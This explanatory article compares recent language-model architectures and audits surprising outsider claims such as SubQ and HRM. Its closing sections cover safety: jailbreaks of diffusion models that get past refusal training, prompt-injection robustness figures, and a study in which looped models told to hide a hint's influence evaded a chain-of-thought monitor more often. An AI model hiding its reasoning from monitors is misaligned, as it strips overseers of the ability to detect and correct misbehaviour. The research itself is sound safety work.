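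The result is also mainly about conversion. Sun thinks the sliding-window hybrids failed because the attention heads that retrieve information from far back had formed early in training, and further training could hardly rebuild them elsewhere. A hybrid that had sliding windows from the start would not have this problem. Qiao and colleagues trained much smaller hybrids that way and found that even the one with the widest window eventually nearly caught up. M2 therefore shows that one way of making a sliding-window hybrid failed in a large model, but it is weak evidence against hybrids in general.

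### MiniMax's third decision

In June 2026 MiniMax released M3, which uses sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) explains the method and tests it in a separate model of 109 billion parameters. The method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small indexer scores all earlier tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, but it selects whole blocks. It ranks them by their highest-scoring token and picks 16, always including the nearest block. The main attention step then uses at most 2,048 tokens. A sliding window of that size would cover only the latest tokens, whereas the indexer can select blocks from anywhere in the earlier text.

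They trained three versions on 3 trillion tokens each: one with full attention, one with sparse attention almost from the start, and one that switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The version that was sparse almost from the start roughly matched full attention on MMLU (67.2 against 67.0) and beat it on RULER at 32,000 tokens (77.5 against 75.0). The converted version did somewhat worse in school mathematics (73.7 against 76.2) and on one programming test (57.9 against 61.0). After extra training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention, so it avoided the collapse that MiniMax had seen with sliding windows.

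Lai and colleagues list a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as a problem to solve. Their quality tests end at 128,000 tokens, but the largest savings they report are at a million, where 2,048 tokens are only 0.2 percent of the text. For software repair and customer service, where the sliding-window hybrid had mixed results, they measured how well the models predict text from such tasks, not how often the models complete them. MiniMax may well have run the missing tests on M3 before its release, but Lai and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and practical use to future work.

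The savings also have a limit. If a text has $N$ tokens, the attention computation in each layer is

$$F_{full} = 2H_q d N^2, \qquad F_{sparse} = H_{kv}d_{idx}N^2 + 4H_q d N k B$$

Here $H_q$ is the number of query heads (64), $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads (4), $d$ the length of each head's vectors (128), $k$ the number of selected blocks and $B$ their size. The first term of $F_{sparse}$ is the indexer's computation, which is quadratic here too. Lai and colleagues calculate that sparse attention needs 28.4 times less computation at a million tokens. Assuming that $d_{idx}$, the length of the indexer's vectors, is also 128 reproduces their figure. Under that assumption, the indexer accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining computation, and the saving can never exceed 32 times.

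The measured speed-ups were smaller, because finding and gathering the selected blocks also takes time. By MiniMax's own figures, at a million tokens the test model read its input 14.2 times as fast as the full-attention version and generated text 7.6 times as fast. For M3 itself, the company reported speed-ups of 9.7 times for reading and 15.6 times for generation at the same length. M3 is a different model, and the comparisons may have used different baselines.

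M3 is consistent with the reasoning behind M2. MiniMax had rejected sliding windows because they cut the model off from distant text, and it distrusted linear attention partly because of linear attention's software. M3's sparse attention keeps a separate entry for each token, which avoids the first problem and reduces the second. Lai and colleagues chose it "to maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure".

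### Moonshot and Alibaba keep their hybrids

In the same month as M2, Moonshot published the opposite conclusion. Kimi Linear has three KDA layers for every full-attention layer, a ratio Moonshot chose after comparing perplexity in small ablations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On text outside the training data, the 3:1 hybrid scored 5.65, compared with 5.66 for a 1:1 hybrid, 5.70 for 7:1 and 5.77 for full attention alone. The difference between 3:1 and 1:1 is too small to mean much, and Moonshot preferred 3:1 because it is more efficient to run.

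In the large comparison, the KDA hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. They tied on MATH. The hybrid's accuracy also rose faster during reinforcement learning on mathematics, the stage at which M1 had problems. Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they claim a sizeable margin "across all evaluated tasks". *Kimi Linear* reports averages over eight long-text scores of 54.5 for the hybrid and 52.2 for the full-attention model, but full attention did better on three of the eight.

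The long-text result depended on small design choices. When Moonshot kept the usual position information in the hybrid's full-attention layers, the hybrid's average fell to 51.8, slightly below full attention's score. The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 51.2, although it had beaten full attention on most of the short tests. A laboratory that had tried only one of these versions could reasonably have concluded that hybrids are worse on long texts.

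Kimi K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier model. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. SGLang puts K3's cache at 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used full attention. A million-token text therefore needs 27 gigabytes of cache instead of 105.

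K3 shows that a hybrid can succeed at the largest scale of any open-weight model so far. It is harder to know whether full attention would have done better, because an otherwise identical model with full attention would cost about as much to train as K3 itself. Moonshot AI reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training computation as its predecessor K2, but this figure covers all the changes, including better data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of KDA alone.

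Alibaba, whose models are called Qwen, made the same choice as Moonshot but used a different linear layer. Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. Alibaba said at release that this mixture had beaten any single kind of layer in its experiments. It also reported that Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, outperformed its older 32-billion-parameter model at about a tenth of the training cost. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention layers, because the older model also used all its parameters for every token.

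Alibaba then moved the design from an experimental model into its main series. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 repeats the same pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. That pattern is close to the hybrid that fell behind full attention on long texts in Moonshot's comparison. Alibaba trained on different data and used its own version of full attention, so its results may well have been better.

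Hybrids have since spread to other developers, and sparse attention is replacing full attention in some of them. Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, also combines KDA with sparse attention. *DeepSeek V4* describes a hybrid that has no linear-time layers and alternates between two kinds of attention over a compressed cache.

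Alibaba has also added sparse attention. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.8 and an indexer similar to DeepSeek's in the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next variant. Laboratories that made opposite choices in the autumn of 2025 have moved closer together. MiniMax has dropped full attention in M3, and Moonshot has dropped it in the layers where K3 still used it.

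### Different evidence or different costs?

MiniMax and Moonshot disagreed less about the evidence than their decisions suggest, because they had tested different designs. MiniMax had tried sliding windows and Lightning Attention, which fades old information but can't erase a particular entry. Moonshot's KDA can erase particular entries. Mamba-2, which also only fades its memory, failed Moonshot's small tests. Both laboratories could therefore be right about the designs they had tried. They also agreed that the main weakness of linear layers is poor retrieval from long texts, which is why Moonshot kept a quarter of its layers as full attention.

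MiniMax and Moonshot differed in how far they trusted tests of moderate size. MiniMax had seen a hybrid pass such tests and then fail at a larger scale, and Sun thought passing better tests would prove little. Moonshot's published comparison stops at 48 billion parameters, well short of M2's size, but Moonshot still built a far larger model with the same basic design. MiniMax's caution was reasonable given the public evidence in October 2025. K3's success makes it look more like a missed opportunity, although K3 uses a better linear layer than the one MiniMax knew.

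The costs and benefits also differed. Hybrids save most on very long texts, and M2 handles up to 192,000 tokens while K3 handles up to a million. In Moonshot's measurements, Kimi Linear was no faster than full attention at reading 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but 2.9 times as fast at a million. A hybrid was therefore worth more to a developer aiming for a million tokens, and Moonshot was willing to pay for the software. In the week after K3's announcement, vLLM's developers were working with Moonshot and the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD to have their program ready when the weights came out (vLLM, 2026). A smaller company, or one with a less prominent model, might not get that help.

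Sunk costs explain little about the laboratories' choices. MiniMax abandoned linear attention even after building two models and their software around it. Differences in candidate designs, text lengths and engineering resources can explain most of the choices, without assuming that any laboratory misread its own results.

### What laboratories don't publish

All of this comes from companies that publish their models' weights, and publishing the weights makes it hard to hide the architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architectures of their leading models, and even less about designs they tried and dropped. Competitors don't necessarily know more. When OpenAI released the open-weight model GPT-OSS, which uses sliding windows in part of its attention, Sun and his colleagues were "pretty surprised to see its structure". They had already given up on their own sliding-window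 hybrids.

Outsiders first learned of those failed hybrids by accident, because MiniMax had left the code for them in M2's public release and people asked why the finished model didn't use it. Most abandoned designs leave no public trace, and open-weight releases can't show what the closed laboratories have tried. Those laboratories may have tested hybrids like Kimi K3 at full scale and found them worse, in which case the public record makes hybrids look better than they are. Or their leading models may already be hybrids, which would mean hybrids are more widely used than the record shows.

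## How are surprising claims from outsiders checked?

Small companies and academic groups also announce new architectures, sometimes with results that no large laboratory has matched. These announcements usually make three claims: the system works as reported, the architecture is the reason, and the advantage will hold at larger scale. Anyone with access can check whether the system works by running it on fresh tests. To show that the architecture is the cause, a tester has to replace it with an ordinary one and keep everything else the same. Only training runs at several sizes can show whether the advantage will hold as the system gets larger. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how easily people mistake evidence that a system works for evidence of the other two claims.

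### What Subquadratic claimed

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, launched a model called SubQ in May 2026. According to a report from The New Stack that SoylentNews reposted, SubQ could take in 12 million tokens at a time, compared with about a million for models from the leading laboratories. The company claimed that its attention method, SSA, ran 52 times as fast as full attention at a million tokens, and that SubQ found 92.1 percent of the facts hidden in texts of 12 million tokens. On MRCR v2, a test of finding several items in a long text, it claimed a score of 83, compared with 74.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

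SSA is a form of sparse attention, which is an old idea. Subquadratic's surprising claim is that SSA selects tokens by their content, as DeepSeek's indexer does, but using computation that grows only in proportion to the text's length. A selector that doesn't compare a token with all earlier ones could easily miss the one that matters, and the company has not explained how SSA avoids this. *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, calls the mechanism "outside the scope of this report".

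Researchers were also skeptical because the company had published the first scores itself and kept the model's weights private, and because dozens of earlier attempts to avoid quadratic scaling had disappointed. One engineer quoted by The Next Web thought SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", a reference to the company whose blood tests did not work. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports a former OpenAI researcher's more specific guess that SubQ was "almost surely a sparse attention fine tune" of an existing open model.

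Some of the company's numbers also had little to do with the architecture. TechDefused repeats the company's claim that running the RULER test at 128,000 tokens costs $2,600 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $8 with SubQ, a ratio of 325. But by the company's figures, SSA is only 7.2 times as fast as full attention at that length. Most of the price gap must come from something else, such as a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

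### What Appen measured

Subquadratic hired Appen, a firm that evaluates AI models, to test its claims. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, published the first results six days after the launch. They timed SSA against FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for full attention, on an NVIDIA B200 chip. At a million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. When the text grew eightfold, from 128,000 tokens to a million, FlashAttention-2's time increased by a factor of 66.6 and SSA's by a factor of 7.95.

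This is good evidence that the measured time grows in proportion to length, at least up to a million tokens. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that a layer with DeepSeek's indexer would need about 43 times as much computation for the same eightfold increase in length. If Appen's timing included the selection step, as its term "end-to-end" suggests, SSA can't contain such an indexer. But Appen published no speed measurements above a million tokens, and Verdict still describes the linear selection as unverified.

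The 56-fold speedup applies only to the attention step. Some news reports presented it as the speedup for the whole model, which also runs feed-forward networks. If attention took up 90 percent of a model's running time, making it 56 times as fast would make the model about 8.6 times as fast.

FlashAttention-2 was also a weak baseline. It dates from 2023, before the B200 existed, and Appen's figures imply that it performed about 425 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifth of what the chip can do. A full-attention program that ran three times as fast on the same chip would reduce SSA's advantage to about 19 times. That would still be a large gain, and SSA used the chip no better than FlashAttention-2 did, so its developers may be able to speed it up too.

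The company's own measurements are harder to interpret. Ramirez and colleagues report the same 56-fold speed-up on an older chip, the H100, where full attention took 54 seconds for one layer at a million tokens. They also count 252 quadrillion operations for such a layer. An H100 running at its full rated speed would need more than four minutes to perform that many, so the timing and the count can't describe the same computation.

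Appen tested quality separately. SubQ scored 81.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and 86.2 percent on the hardest part of MRCR, which uses texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. It averaged 95.6 percent on RULER at 128,000 tokens. There it always found the hidden fact when there was only one, but its accuracy fell to 68 percent on the task with the most keys to tell apart.

Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh state that Appen worked independently and had access only to Subquadratic's API (the interface through which customers send requests to a model), not the weights. Nobody can profile a single layer through an API, so Appen must also have had some way of running the attention code directly. The speed test measured that code, while the quality tests measured answers from a remote service. The published results don't establish that the service ran the same code with the same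 settings.

Because Subquadratic paid for the evaluation, it may also have influenced which tests Appen ran. The company later stopped relying on one of those tests, MRCR, to choose between versions of its model, because Ramirez and colleagues found that versions with high MRCR scores were often worse at analysing contracts and large bodies of code. In May, the company had claimed to beat GPT-5.5 on MRCR.

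### Was SubQ tested at 12 million tokens?

Appen published a test of SubQ's long-context retrieval on June 16, four days before Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026) reported that nobody had yet measured the 12 million tokens announced at launch. For the test, described in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval*, Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) hid one fact in each of 50 long texts and asked the model to repeat it. The Small model succeeded every time at 1 and 2 million tokens. At 6 and 12 million, Appen tested a "nano variant", which found the fact in 98 percent of cases.

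Ramirez and colleagues credit the 98 percent to SubQ-1.1-Small itself, which is a mistake unless the company ran a separate test of that model and got exactly the same score. One of their captions even gives 100 percent at all four lengths. So Appen did test a Subquadratic model at 12 million tokens, but apparently not the one the company advertised with the result.

The test was also small and easy. The model succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to nearly 100 percent. Ramirez and colleagues report that the model attends to 0.13 percent of token pairs at this length. A token in a 12-million-token text has 6 million predecessors on average, so SSA selects about 8,000 of them. Selecting the right 8,000 is impressive, but a lone fact in unrelated text is about the easiest thing to select. A lawyer who asks how five clauses of a contract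 interact needs the model to select all five, even if none resembles the question.

### What the borrowed model changes

The former OpenAI researcher was right about SubQ's origins. Subquadratic explains in *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) that it took an existing open-weight model, replaced its full attention with SSA and trained it on roughly another trillion tokens. It did not name the original model there.

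The claim to have built a new class of language model is weaker because SubQ's knowledge and programming ability came largely from the original model, whose developers paid for most of the training. Ramirez and colleagues report 85.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but without the original model's score, it is unclear whether SSA preserved that model's abilities or slightly damaged them. The researchers acknowledge that early versions got better at retrieval but worse at questions that require knowledge.

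Subquadratic's admission that it converted an existing model does not refute its claim about attention. DeepSeek-V3.2 also began as a conversion, and MiniMax's failed conversions to sliding windows show that the process does not always work. A conversion could provide a cleaner test than a new model, because the original is a natural baseline. Subquadratic could give the original the same extra training with its full attention intact and publish both sets of scores. This would take a lot of compute at a million tokens, but much less at 128,000.

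No such comparison has appeared. Ramirez and colleagues found that training on long texts was the most consistent way to improve retrieval, but they admit that they never tried the same training on a different architecture, so another design might have done as well. The tests are fairly good evidence that SubQ can retrieve facts from very long texts, but little evidence that SSA makes it accurate. There is much stronger evidence that SSA makes it fast.

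### Savant

Subquadratic released a successor called Savant in December 2026 with a context window of 4 million tokens, although the company had promised 12 million in May. Co-founder Alex Whedon told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to 4 million first (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*). That may be true, but the smaller window prevents customers of the new model from checking the original claim.

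Researchers can check some of Subquadratic's claims. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a score of 92.6 on RULER at 4 million tokens. It also gives the wait before the first word as 10.28 seconds for a million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million, so four times the text takes 4.4 times as long. With full attention, the time for the attention step would grow sixteenfold. According to Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence*, anyone can sign up and pay $0.10 per million input tokens, so timing one request of 4 million tokens costs about 40 cents. This test would not be conclusive, because a company can assign more chips to longer requests.

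Independent replications are harder to find. Appen's seems to be the only published outside test of SubQ at 12 million tokens. The scores in Subquadratic's December announcement come from its own tests. The company promised a second outside evaluation, with public results for individual questions, in *We're Partnering with LayerLens to Evaluate SubQ* (2026).

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

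Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released its code when it announced a surprising result in June 2025, so outsiders could run experiments on its model that only Subquadratic can run on SubQ. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM), Guan Wang and colleagues described a network of 27 million parameters with two connected parts, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, and compared this arrangement to the brain. HRM scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, had scored 34.5 percent.

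In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published an audit titled *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden from developers, which was lower than its score on the public puzzles but still remarkable for such a small model. The claim that HRM worked therefore held up reasonably well on the original benchmark, though HRM scored only 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

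The auditors then tested whether HRM's hierarchical architecture, which had attracted most of the attention, was the cause of its results, and found that it contributed little. They replaced the two-part network with an ordinary transformer of about the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

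Much more of the score came from running the network in a loop. HRM produces an answer, feeds its internal state back in and produces a new one, up to 16 times. Adding a single round of this refinement raised the score by 13 points. Refinement mattered especially during training. A model trained with many rounds did much better even when the auditors ran it for only one round at test time.

The training data explained much of the rest. HRM trains on the example pairs that come with the test puzzles, though not on the solutions it has to find. When ARC Prize trained it on only those pairs, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent in ARC Prize's run of the full training recipe. So most of its ability came from practising on the puzzles it would be tested on, and only a little from skill learned on other puzzles. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code that it learns in training,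 so it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. This made the comparison with o3-mini-high misleading, because o3-mini-high could answer a puzzle it had never seen.

### What the Tiny Recursive Model added

An ablation can show that a component contributes little, but not whether a better design exists without it. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, introduced such a design in her October 2025 paper, *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model, the small latent-reasoning model mentioned earlier, replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network and has about a quarter as many parameters. It scored about 45 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with HRM's 55 percent.

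Her ablations show that the method of calculating training adjustments matters more than the hierarchy. To save memory, HRM's developers calculated these adjustments from only the last steps of each round of reasoning. They justified the shortcut with a mathematical argument that the network would settle into a stable state. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that it did, and used the whole round instead. Going back to the shortcut in her model reduced the Sudoku score from 87 to about 57 percent. HRM's developers were therefore right that repeated refinement can make a tiny network surprisingly capable, but largely wrong about why it does.

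The best kind of layer depended on the puzzle. On Sudoku, whose grid is small and always the same size, her model did better without attention. On ARC-AGI-1, removing attention reduced the score from about 45 to 30 percent. A developer who tested only Sudoku might have concluded that attention was unnecessary.

Neither model provides much evidence about how well refinement works at larger scale. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made her model worse, probably because it memorised its small training set. Refinement might still work in a large model with plenty of data, but researchers can't predict that by extrapolating from a model that gets worse as it grows.

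### An earlier case: Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A similar dispute had taken place in 2024 over Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). An ordinary network multiplies numbers by learned weights and then applies a fixed function, while a KAN learns the functions, as flexible curves called splines. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that KANs were more accurate than larger ordinary networks on small mathematical and scientific problems. Many enthusiasts expected KANs to replace ordinary networks generally.

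Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang then compared KANs with ordinary networks in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison*, using equal numbers of parameters or equal computation. Ordinary networks generally did better at image, language and audio tasks, while KANs did better at representing mathematical formulas. When the researchers put the KAN's spline functions into an ordinary network, it matched or beat the KAN at formulas too. The original result was real, but it came from the spline functions, which ordinary networks can also use.

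### Did the sceptics say what would convince them?

Some of SubQ's critics said what evidence they would need. In May 2026, Tech Jack Solutions, a website that advises businesses, listed an entry in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities as the minimum for taking the benchmark claims seriously. It also wanted a paper on how the mechanism works and a third-party test of finding hidden facts at 10 million tokens or more. Appen's June test only partly meets the last condition, because Subquadratic paid for it and it tested the nano variant. Subquadratic's technical report does not meet the condition about the mechanism. By the summer, someone using these criteria would have been somewhat less doubtful, but not convinced.

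The company confirmed the researcher's prediction of a fine-tune. The remark about Theranos was less useful because it allowed for only a historic breakthrough or a fraud, and the evidence so far fits neither. After Appen's tests, Verdict moved to a middle position, concluding that Subquadratic had probably built something real and useful even if its strongest claims were questionable.

ARC Prize is the clearest example of sceptical researchers following the evidence. It found that HRM's hierarchy hardly mattered, but it did not dismiss the whole approach. It tested the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 40 percent on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, and gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the model first place in its 2025 paper awards. Its review of that year's competition treated refinement loops as the main theme. ARC Prize could work out which parts of HRM mattered because it had the code.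 Subquadratic has a commercial reason to keep SSA secret, but as long as it does, even a fair-minded critic can't find out how much of SubQ's accuracy comes from SSA.

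## Can tests show that one architecture is safer than another?

HRM's hierarchy got credit for results that came mostly from training and refinement. Researchers can make the same mistake with safety results, because how safely a model behaves depends on its training data, safety training and the controls around it, as well as its architecture.

### What the architecture can affect

| Safety property | What the architecture affects | What else affects it |
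|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | How much a model can work out between one written token and the next | Whether training favours short or informative reasoning, and whether the developer lets anyone read it |
| Interpretable internals | Whether information sits in separate entries or in one blended summary | Whether training keeps the network simple, and whether outsiders can get the weights |
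| Safety training that holds | Whether the model can produce text in ways the training did not cover | How much safety training it had, of what kind, and which filters check its answers |

Factors outside the architecture can affect a safety test more than the architecture does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, partly by reading summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The interface that delivers the summaries was at fault, so the same problem would have hidden the reasoning of any model.

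### The safety-training confound

Suppose a laboratory compares a transformer with a prototype of a rival architecture. The transformer is a finished product that had safety training on 100,000 example conversations, while the prototype had only 5,000. The laboratory sends 1,000 harmful requests to each, and the transformer refuses 950 and the prototype 700. The prototype looks more dangerous, but the result can't show whether the architecture or the training made the difference.

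A matched experiment could. The laboratory would train both architectures on the same text until they were about equally capable, and make two copies of each. One copy would get the 5,000 safety examples and the other the 100,000. All four models would then face the same new requests. These are two results it might get, again hypothetical:

| Share of harmful requests refused | 5,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
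|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72% | 95% |
| Challenger, if training explains the gap | 70% | 94% |
| Challenger, if architecture explains much of it | 70% | 79% |

If the challenger reaches 94 percent, the original gap came almost entirely from training, and the remaining one or two points could easily be chance. If it reaches only 79 percent, the same additional training helped it much less than it helped the transformer. Even then, the cause might be the safety training method, because researchers developed most of these methods on transformers. The laboratory would have to tune the method for each architecture before attributing the gap to the design. It would also need to repeat the training from different random starting points and include harmless requests in the test, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

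With GPT-6 Astra, a possible change of architecture coincided with new safety training. News reports say the model uses a design new to OpenAI's products. It is also much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at resisting attempts to manipulate it. For example, it withstood 99.79 percent of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, up from 96.23 percent for Sol. OpenAI credits its new robustness training for the improvement, but someone who knew only about the architecture might credit that instead. OpenAI also points out that the prompts in one of its other tests were written to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse by comparison.

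Diffusion language models provide better evidence that architecture can matter. An ordinary model writes from left to right, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers by teaching it to begin with a refusal. A diffusion model can fill in any part of the text first. *The Devil behind the Mask* (2025) reported that diffusion models with safety training often failed to refuse when a request exploited this way of writing. This weakness depends on the architecture, but it need not be permanent. *A2D* (2025) describes safety training that teaches diffusion models to stop wherever harmful text appears, which reduced the success rate of such attacks from over 80 percent to almost zero. The architecture stayed the same, so the earlier failures showed mainly that the old training didn't suit it.

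A linear-time model has a fixed-size memory, so it could lose a safety rule given at the start of a long conversation. The recall failures described earlier make this plausible, but they involve arbitrary details such as phone numbers. A rule that the model uses throughout the conversation may be much easier to retain, and a hybrid model can still look it up with its full-attention layers.

### Do interpretability methods carry over?

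Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network, and it was unclear whether their methods would work beyond transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods on early versions of Mamba and RWKV, the linear-time designs introduced above.

In one method, researchers steer a model by recording its internal vectors when it shows some behaviour and when it shows the opposite, then adding the average difference to its vectors while it writes. Another, the tuned lens, translates the vectors in a middle layer into a guess at the next token, which shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer. In the third, researchers trained models to give false answers under certain conditions, then tried to recover the true answers from the models' internals.

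Most of the methods worked on the recurrent models, and some worked better when the researchers used the compressed memory that transformers lack. So a memory that blends information from earlier tokens may still be interpretable. But these methods rely on vectors that pass from layer to layer, which both kinds of model have. The study provides less evidence about methods that trace which earlier token an attention head draws on. It also tested small models that predate Gated DeltaNet and the large hybrids, so its results are best treated as early evidence that many of the methods can transfer.

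### What did readable weights cost?

Researchers can also train a transformer to be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple skills, they then looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can still perform the skill. One skill was closing a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

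The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar loss. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model became much worse at the task, which shows that it relied on that circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights, and found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

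Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 0.01 or less. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability, but a laboratory could hardly accept that much extra computation in a leading model. Sparse models may be more practical as a way to explain existing models. The researchers trained sparse models together with "bridges" that convert between the sparse models' internal vectors and those of a dense model.

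Weight sparsity is arguably a training method rather than a new architecture, because the model performs the same operations as any other transformer. If so, the 16-fold difference is within one architecture, between two transformers with similar loss, which is evidence against a simple ranking of architectures by readability.

### Could reasoning disappear from the text?

Readable reasoning is more closely connected to architecture. Overseers can search a model's written reasoning steps, called its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity. The paper's many authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

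While a transformer produces a token, information moves only upward through its layers, and only that token goes from the top back to the bottom. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write some of them down. Latent reasoning removes this need by feeding internal numbers back into the network, so a model could solve a long problem without writing any intermediate steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore urged developers to consider how a new architecture would affect monitoring before adopting it.

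Critics reply that the written steps are not always faithful to what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Both models write ordinary chains of thought, so being able to read a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

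This reply is strongest for easy tasks. A model can use a simple hint with almost no reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models hints that took substantial reasoning to use. The models rarely used these hints, and when they did, they wrote out their reasoning. Monitoring may therefore work best for misbehaviour that needs careful planning, which is also where latent reasoning would weaken it most. How much protection monitoring gives depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

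### Testing looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for example, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer steps. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens than a single pass allows.

Researchers can change the number of loops in an already trained Ouro model, which allows an unusually well-controlled test. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of task. They gave the model a hint, and a separate monitor model judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the hint had influenced the answer. In some tests they also told the model to hide this influence.

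Their score allows for questions the model would have got right anyway. If $p_1$ is the share of correct answers with the hint and $p_0$ the share without it, at least a fraction $R$ of the correct answers must be due to the hint:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(\frac{m}{R},\,1\right)$$

Here $m$ is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags when the model has the hint. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time with the hint and 20 percent without it. Then $R$ is 0.75, and a monitor that flags 60 percent of the correct answers given with the hint scores 0.8.

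When the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was instructed to conceal the hint, going from four loops to eight reduced its score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic puzzles, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science questions and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering questions. The other five kinds of task showed no consistent decline. In one logic puzzle, the model with four loops openly worked toward the hinted answer. With six loops, it used the hint to check its own reasoning, and with eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the hint.

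The chains of thought had not become systematically shorter, and the models solved about as many problems as before, so changes in length or accuracy don't explain the drop. Differences in training can't explain it either, because the weights were identical throughout. But four loops is Ouro's default, and a model trained to use eight might behave differently. Wang and colleagues also ran each question only four times per condition, so the score for any single question is imprecise.

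This test shows an effect of additional computation between tokens, which doesn't require looping. An ordinary 64-layer transformer performs as many layer steps as a 32-layer stack that runs twice. To examine looping itself, Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the hint, Nanbeige averaged 78.8 percent and the others between 66.2 and 79.3. This is some evidence that looping doesn't make a model unusually hard to monitor, but it is weaker than the Ouro result because the seven models had different training data and safety training, the same confound as in the hypothetical example.

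### Why did GPT-6 Astra become harder to monitor?

The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and using many more loops.

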